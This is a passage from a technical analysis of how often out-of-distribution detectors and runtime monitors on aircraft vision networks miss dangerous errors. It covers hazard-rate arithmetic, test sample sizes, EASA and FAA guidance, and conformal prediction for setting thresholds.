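The table shows where the two cases differ, but the change in m from 0.54 to 0.34 does not. An assessor can multiply each entry by the rate of abnormal inputs to get a frequency, then compare it with a limit for that severity. Kaplan and Garrick express uncertainty about the frequencies by drawing a family of curves, each with its own level of confidence.

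#### What the weights are still good for

Weights that are too uncertain for a safety claim can still help a team make the many decisions that need only rough values, such as how to divide up the tests. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) sorts the situations that autonomous vehicles meet into classes and allocates tests according to how severe a failure in each class would be and how reliable the software has been there. It updates the allocation as new data arrive from vehicles in operation.

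By a standard result on stratified sampling, the estimate of m is most precise when the number of tests on each kind is proportional to pᵢhᵢ√(bᵢ(1 − bᵢ)). In the invented example, with 1,000 tests for the three kinds other than adversarial inputs, the team should run about 409 on near shifts, 91 on far shifts and 500 on sensor faults. Testing in proportion to frequency alone would leave only 91 for sensor faults.

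Another decision is where to set the alarm threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues' lower threshold had a false alarm rate 2.7 percentage points above their higher one's, but missed only about a tenth as many runway-free crops. Suppose that the lower threshold misses 1% of runway-free crops and the higher one 10%, and that there is one such crop for every 1,000 normal ones. For every million normal crops, the lower threshold then prevents 90 misses and causes 27,000 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss is more than 300 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the team does not need to know whether the true ratio is 1,000 or 100,000.

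### Counting only dangerous errors

The simplest measure of harm assigns 1 to a miss that coincides with a dangerous error in the network's output and 0 to any other miss. Assessors then don't have to decide how many minor events equal a disaster. If every wrong output counts as dangerous, the result is the missed error rate.

In a separate 2023 conference paper, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge all monitors this way. At the time, most papers still scored detectors on whether they could identify images from another dataset. Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and call everything else "out of model scope". A perfect OOD detector would still miss some errors and reject some correct outputs, because a network can be wrong on familiar inputs and correct on unfamiliar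 ones.

Their experiments covered 54 combinations of dataset and network. They used three collections of small images as normal data and built nine abnormal sets for each from new objects, altered images and adversarial attacks. They simulated a perfect OOD detector and also compared six real monitors, which ranked differently under the two ways of scoring. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of each feature in the training images and raises an alarm when an input falls outside those ranges. It caught the most errors of the six but did not stand out at identifying OOD images. A team that chose its monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

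The change of target also affects how engineers should build a monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of 50,000 images from its own training data, and such images tend to have unusual features that widen the recorded ranges. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. The improvement is small but consistent across the experiments. The comparison between monitors is somewhat optimistic because five of them need a threshold, and the researchers used the best threshold for each test set, which a team could not know in advance.

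Li and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2025 by asking what the detectors measure. They trained a simple classifier to separate normal images from abnormal ones using the features of networks trained on ImageNet. They gave it examples of both kinds of image, an advantage a real detector never has. The classifier still could not separate the two cleanly on the harder sets, so no detector that uses those features could either, at least with a similarly simple rule. Using only the features that best revealed one abnormal set improved detection of that set but worsened detection of others. At a 5% false alarm rate, scores based on the network's uncertainty missed more than 60% of abnormal images on average.

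Part of this criticism is weaker when the aim is to catch errors. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector flags a normal photograph that shows several objects, since the photograph is not OOD. But the network is more likely to misclassify such a photograph, so an alarm may be useful. When the network confidently gives a new object a known label and the detector misses it, the failure is equally serious whether the aim is to catch errors or to detect OOD inputs.

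They also recommend deciding whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. Coping is often better for mild changes in appearance. The two aims can conflict. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images improved its detection of most kinds of new objects, but reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.

Later work has adopted the idea of model scope in different forms. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever distribution the input comes from. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies the idea to a landing network's internal representation. An input is in scope if that representation contains the meaningful features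 on which the network's output is known to depend. Otherwise, the system should discard the output. Software can check this rule in flight, when the right answer is unknown. The output could still be wrong when the features are present, so such a monitor also needs a measured missed error rate.

#### What this gains and what it leaves open

The main advantage of this weighting is that harmless shifts no longer count. In Dario and colleagues' test with light fog, for example, the network correctly located the runway in about three quarters of the foggy images that the monitor missed. The calculation also includes errors on ordinary images.

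The result depends on which wrong outputs the team counts as dangerous. Dario and colleagues apply the same 70% overlap limit at every distance, but a poorly placed box may do no harm at 3 nautical miles and serious harm just before touchdown. A team would need to derive its own limit from the position error the aircraft can tolerate at each point of the approach.

The frequencies of different inputs do not drop out. Let pᵢ now be the share of all inputs, including normal ones, that belong to kind i. Let eᵢ be the share of these on which the output is dangerously wrong, and dᵢ the share of those errors that raise no alarm. The missed error rate is then

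Σᵢ pᵢeᵢdᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ,

which has the same form as the weighted figure m, with eᵢ in place of the harm. This is an improvement, because a team can measure eᵢ by running the network on labelled images, while hᵢ takes judgment. But eᵢ changes whenever engineers retrain the network, and pᵢ still depends on where and when the aircraft flies.

For example, suppose a network makes dangerous errors on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of hazy ones, and its monitor misses half the errors in clear air and a tenth of those in haze. On a route where 1% of images are hazy, the missed error rate is 37%. On a route where 20% are hazy, it is 13%. The second route has the lower rate, but it also has more undetected dangerous errors, about 1,400 per million images compared with 545 on the first.

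## Using a missed detection figure in an aviation safety assessment

Aviation authorities limit how often each failure condition may occur per flight hour, so a missed detection figure helps an assessor only if it leads to such a rate. Suppose that a team has sorted the abnormal conditions into classes. For class i, let λᵢ be the number of occurrences per flight hour, eᵢ the probability that the model makes a dangerous error during an occurrence, and dᵢ the missed error rate, here the probability that no alarm comes in time, given such an error. The hazard rate is then

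H = Σᵢ λᵢeᵢdᵢ.

An occurrence is a whole encounter, such as one approach in haze, and may last for hundreds of frames. The team has to measure dᵢ on occurrences in which the model is wrong. Using the missed detection rate for all hazy approaches would assume that the detector works equally well whether or not the model is wrong.

### One class worked through

Suppose that an aircraft meets haze on 0.001 approaches per flight hour and that the network's guidance is dangerously wrong on 30% of them. If undetected wrong guidance is a hazardous condition, its limit for a large aeroplane is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Then

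0.001 × 0.3 × d ≤ 10⁻⁷, so d ≤ 3.3 × 10⁻⁴.

The detector can miss at most one error in 3,000. If the assessor gives the detector no credit and assumes it misses every error (d = 1), haze can occur at most once in three million flight hours, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Alternatively, the engineers could improve the network until it is wrong on at most one hazy approach in 10,000.

The calculation assigns the whole limit for this failure condition to haze. If ten classes shared the limit equally, the detector could miss only one error in 30,000.

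### How much testing the claim needs

If the true missed error rate is d, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on d is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. To support a claim of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, a team needs about 9,000 trials without a miss. With one miss, it needs about 14,200 trials, and with two, about 18,900.

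Each trial must be a case where the network is dangerously wrong. This happens on 30% of hazy approaches, so 9,000 trials take about 30,000 hazy approaches. Counting undetected errors per hazy approach, instead of estimating e and d separately, would take just as many. The team would have to show that e × d is below 10⁻⁴, which also requires 30,000 hazy approaches without an undetected error.

The next table repeats the calculation for the three severities, with haze just as frequent and the network just as fallible.

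| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Highest missed error rate | Errors to catch without a miss | Hazy approaches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 3.3% | 89 | 300 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 0.033% | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00033% | 900,000 | 3,000,000 |

A test campaign could plausibly include 300 hazy approaches. Collecting 30,000 in ordinary service would take 30 million flight hours, so a team would have to seek out haze deliberately or simulate it. Simulated haze is valid evidence only if the detector misses it as often as real haze.

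An assessment that claims no credit for the detector still needs statistical evidence. To show from service experience that haze occurs less than 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a fleet would have to fly about nine million hours without encountering any.

### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera that takes six images a second produces 9,000 frames in 25 minutes, but those frames would come from only a few approaches. Within each approach, the same network processes images of the same runway through the same haze. Even if a detector caught the error in every frame, that would therefore be little evidence that it is reliable.

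Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors from persistent ones. An isolated error may disappear if a single pixel changes, and the next frame is no more likely than usual to be wrong. But if the network had little training data for a situation, or the situation is intrinsically hard, the errors continue for as long as the situation lasts. Errors caused by haze are probably persistent, and a detector that misses one will probably miss the next.

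A common rough correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of frames in each approach and ρ is the correlation between two frames from the same approach. One minute of video has 360 frames, which count as about two independent trials if ρ = 0.5 and about ten if ρ = 0.1. Reaching 9,000 trials would take about 4,500 approaches on which the network is wrong throughout if ρ = 0.5, or about 920 if ρ = 0.1. Since ρ is hard to know in advance, the safest choice is to count each approach once.

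Treating frames as independent can also make a poor detector look excellent. Dario and colleagues' input-statistics monitor missed about 80% of the network's errors on unmodified runway images. If misses on successive frames were independent, the probability of missing an error on all 60 frames in ten seconds would be 0.8⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 200 times lower than the haze example requires. If the misses were perfectly correlated, the probability would be 80%.

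### What the authorities ask for

The most detailed published guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It is not yet a regulation, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives. The objectives require an applicant to design a system that can monitor three things:

- whether its inputs are inside the operational design domain, in both range and distribution;
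- whether its outputs are within the performance limits;
- whether its confidence in those outputs is high enough.

The applicant must also record the results.

For inputs outside the domain, EASA expects a combination of monitoring and functions that keep the system safe. It notes that checking inputs against the domain's limits could be fairly simple for inputs with few dimensions but much harder for images, where it suggests an OOD detector "could be envisaged". None of these objectives requires a missed detection rate.

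If a safety assessment is quantitative, EASA wants performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode of the learned component occurs. An applicant who relies on a monitor to make those failures less likely would presumably also have to estimate conservatively how often the monitor fails. Estimating failure rates departs from normal practice, since aviation assigns no failure rate to conventional software and relies on the rigour of its development. EASA acknowledges that connecting probabilities from machine learning to a safety analysis is challenging. It also warns that the usual bounds on a model's error are averages, which can hide a class of inputs on which the model does badly.

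The 2021 report that EASA wrote with Daedalean covers OOD tests in more depth. Cima and colleagues list the two error probabilities among the properties that characterise such a test, but they set no value for either. They write that the required confidence depends on the safety argument for the whole system and on whether the test is used in development or in flight. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

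EASA's rules were still proposals in September 2026. In an overview for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) lists two recent documents:

- **NPA 2025-07**, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, describes it as the first element of a two-stage proposal.
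- **Proposed Issue 03** of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, and EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which no human is present.

Neither EASA's summary of the first document nor its announcement of the second mentions a missed detection rate. The conference overview suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they detect and manage data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but not how often a monitor would miss such drift or behaviour.

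The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work but contains no certification requirements. The FAA also published Balduzzi and colleagues' study of the Daedalean landing system, but as research rather than as a requirement.

The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025 they presented its seventh draft, which was then out for ballot and consultation (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

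The draft standard and EASA's guidance also limit how critical a learned component may be. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, normally for items whose failure could be catastrophic, through B for hazardous conditions and C for major ones. The draft standard stops at level C, and EASA will not at first accept learned components that contain items at level A or B. The haze example with a limit of 10⁻⁷ would therefore normally fall outside both documents' limits, unless the rest of the system kept a wrong output from causing a hazardous condition. For a major condition, the same detector could have a missed error rate of up to 3.3%, which 89 independent errors could support. Measuring a rate for each class therefore looks feasible for the components that authorities are likely to approve first.

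### Giving the detector no credit

The most cautious option is to set d to 1 in every class and show that the system is safe without the detector. The assessor then needs no missed detection figure, but the engineers have to make dangerous conditions rarer, improve the network, or add an independent source of guidance, such as satellite navigation, to catch the network's errors.

Cima and colleagues give reasons for caution about relying on a trusted monitor that watches a complex function and switches to a simpler backup when something goes wrong. A taxiing aircraft can often stop, but for an aircraft in flight, finding a safe backup may be the hardest part of the design. The monitor may also need to be as complex as the function it watches in order to recognise danger, in which case engineers might do better to put that complexity into the function itself. Even a perfect monitor only detects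 the function's failures and does not make them less frequent.

One experimental taxiing system used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal images, to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The system's designers did not treat the autoencoder as a trusted component or use it to enforce safety.

However, Cima and colleagues also consider an OOD detector essential. A network's measured performance applies only to inputs from the expected distribution, so a detector has to check that the inputs still come from it. They recommend assigning a high assurance level to the network, its tracking software and the detector together, and keeping that level even if another monitor checks them. They leave how to earn credit from such a monitor to future work.

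A detector is still useful when the safety assessment gives it no numerical credit. Hodge and colleagues identify places throughout development where OOD detection can support a safety argument, and EASA asks applicants to record data in service to check that their design assumptions still hold. For example, a team could learn from logged alarms that haze is more common on a new route than it assumed.

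But this option may rule out useful systems. In the haze example, the network alone would have to be 3,000 times better than it is. A team that could find 30,000 hazy approaches to prove this could use them to test the detector instead.

### Credit for listed classes only

An assessor can instead set d to the upper bound from the test for each class the team has tested, and to 1 for everything else. The next table is an invented example with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. It assumes that the detector missed nothing in any test and that a check for repeated frames guards against the freeze.

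| Class | Occurrences per hour | Error probability | Errors tested | Bound on d | Undetected per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Dirty lens | 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 30 | 0.1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Frozen frame | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 300 | 0.01 | 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Total** | | | | | **6.2 × 10⁻⁸** |

Thirty trials are enough for the dirty lens because it is rare, while low sun needs 1,000. The total leaves 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for dangerous errors in unlisted conditions, where the assessment gives the detector no credit. Showing from service experience alone that these errors are that rare would take about 79 million flight hours without one, so the team would also need other arguments.

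Each of the three bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three hold is at least 85%, not 95%. The occurrence rates and error probabilities are also uncertain and need their own margins. The team should also test combinations of conditions, such as low sun on a dirty lens, as separate classes, or give the detector no credit for them.

#### One conservative figure for all classes

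A simpler method applies the worst listed class to every class. If d_max is the highest bound, then

H ≤ d_max × Σᵢ λᵢeᵢ.

The missed error rate for any mixture of the listed classes is at most d_max, so this figure stays valid when an airline changes its routes or a winter is unusually foggy. The assessor needs only the total rate of dangerous errors, not the rate for each class. Using d_max also avoids disputes about whether a particular approach was hazy or the lens was dirty. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar worst case across satellites.

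The single figure can be far too pessimistic. In the table above, d_max is 0.1, which comes from the dirty lens and mostly reflects the small number of tests. Applying it everywhere raises the total to 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the limit, although the total calculated with separate bounds is well below the limit. The single figure can also give the detector almost no credit. Balduzzi and colleagues' detector would accept about 96% of frozen frames at its lower threshold, so if the list included frozen frames without a separate check for them, the single figure would reduce the calculated hazard by less than 4%.

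Using the worst-class figure also rewards a team for not looking for new weaknesses, because finding one can raise the figure but never lower it. Separate bounds reduce this problem, because a rare new class adds little to the total. The worst-class figure also doesn't cover unlisted classes, even though it appears cautious.

Separate bounds are therefore a better basis for a safety claim. The worst-class figure works better within a group of similar conditions whose individual frequencies are unknown, such as dust, salt and insects on a lens.

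### Monitoring the operating conditions

Some abnormal conditions don't need an image-based detector, because ordinary instruments measure them. A rule can compare altitude or speed with a fixed limit, and the assessor can calculate the chance of a missed violation from the instrument's accuracy and failure rate.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of such rules at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The scenario was an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A six-rotor drone carried a downward-facing camera over an airfield with mannequins on the ground, and a neural network searched the images for people.

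The aircraft was allowed to fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres a second, but the operational design domain of the network was narrower:

- a height of 20 to 50 metres, calculated from the satellite position and a terrain map;
- a speed of at most 10 metres a second;
- a camera tilt of at most 10 degrees;
- a position inside one of four overlapping areas of the airfield.

The engineers chose these values using the available training data and their own judgment. They made twelve flights and deliberately broke a limit on height, speed or tilt in six of them.

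The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587. In these, the network found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images that met the limits on height, speed and tilt, it found 87% of the people, and 96% of its detections were correct.

These results also give a rough missed error rate for the rules. The labelled images contained 684 people, of whom the network found about 349 and missed about 335. If everyone it found was in an image inside the limits, those images contained about 401 people, of whom it missed 52. This is the upper bound, so the rules left at most 16% of the missed people without an alarm. This low rate depends on the six flights that broke the limits. On a flight that stayed within the limits, the rules would raise no alarm, so their missed error rate would be 100%. The network would still miss 13% of the people,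 which is far too many for a landing decision based on a single image.

Rules about the flight cannot detect a problem with the camera either. On the last flight, the engineers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the image. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera pointing straight down, so it broke none of the limits on height, speed and tilt.

Torens and colleagues therefore also measured the same four image properties as Dario and colleagues' monitor. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the amount of edges was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so any threshold between these values would separate the two groups perfectly. But this test covered one kind of blur on one flight, and Dario and colleagues' monitor missed 85% of the network's errors under moderate frosted blur.

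With a rule, the per-hour calculation uses the probability that an instrument fails to show the violation instead of the detector's missed error rate. Suppose an aircraft leaves its permitted height range 0.001 times per hour, the network is then wrong 30% of the time, and the height measurement fails to show the violation once in 100,000 cases. The contribution is 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within the limit.

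It therefore helps to cover as many classes of out-of-distribution (OOD) input as possible with operating rules. For example, many large airports measure visibility along the runway, so a rule could bar a landing system from using its camera below a set visibility. Handling fog would then depend much less on the OOD detector, though not all fog would be covered, because smaller airports often lack the equipment and a patch of fog can form after the last report. No instrument reports that a taxiway looks like a runway, so detecting semantic shifts like this still depends on the image.

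### Statistical guarantees on missed alarms

A designer can also use conformal prediction to set the threshold for a target miss rate. This method sets a threshold from the ranks of past scores and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. It limits missed alarms when the scores come from examples of danger, and the false alarm rate when they come from normal images.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, used it this way for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is partly unknown. In their example, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. The flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor should warn the pilot at least a quarter of a second earlier. It works as follows:

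1. Simulate the manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until 50 runs have become unsafe.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its last three recorded states.
3. Score each prediction by its squared distance from the nearest unsafe example minus its squared distance from the nearest safe one, so that a low score means danger.
4. Put the scores of the N unsafe runs in ascending order and set the threshold at number k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the highest acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
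5. In flight, raise an alarm when the score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If a future unsafe run is exchangeable with the 50 sampled ones, meaning that every ordering of the 51 is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51. With ε = 10%, k is 46, so the alarm misses the new run only if that run's score ranks in the last five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

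Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten separate sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 further runs. Its average miss rate stayed below the target. It also gave fewer false alarms than most of the alternatives they tried, though a simpler score based on predicted sideways acceleration did better. That score requires knowing the exact safety limit in advance, which may be impossible for more complicated hazards.

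#### What the guarantee depends on

The simulator produced both the sampled runs and the test runs, so the experiment could not test how the miss rate changes if real unsafe flights differ from simulated ones. The guarantee holds only if future unsafe runs are statistically exchangeable with the sampled ones. It no longer applies if the real aircraft's parameters lie outside the simulated range or the pilot flies a different manoeuvre. The miss rate is also an average over the simulated aircraft, so an aircraft with an unusual combination of parameters could have a much higher rate on every flight.

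The number of samples also limits how low the target can be. With 50 unsafe runs, ε can be no lower than 1/51, or about 2%. For any lower ε, k is 51 but there are only 50 scores, so only a monitor that always raises an alarm meets the target. The haze example's figure of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ would need at least 2,999 samples.

Even 2,999 examples would support a weaker claim than the earlier test does, because the guarantee also averages over all the sets of examples the team might have drawn. In the standard version of the method, which uses separate examples to build the score and to set the threshold, a monitor calibrated on 2,999 examples has a 37% chance of a true miss rate above the target. To be 95% confident that one particular monitor meets the target, the team needs 8,986 examples. A test with no misses requires the same number, because a threshold set to just include all 8,986 examples has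 in effect caught every one of them.

For a runway camera, the examples would be approaches on which the network was dangerously wrong. A team can produce them for some listed faults by fault injection, and could then set a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate for each of those faults. It cannot draw examples from a class of faults that nobody has listed.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A score that barely separates danger from normal operation can still meet any missed detection target, but only by raising an alarm almost all the time. In the BROAD benchmark, ViM had an AUROC of 95.8% on photographs of new objects. If its scores were Gaussian with equal variance, it would have to raise an alarm on 83% of normal images to reduce its missed detection rate to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. To achieve that rate with only 1% false alarms, it would need an AUROC of about 99.997%.
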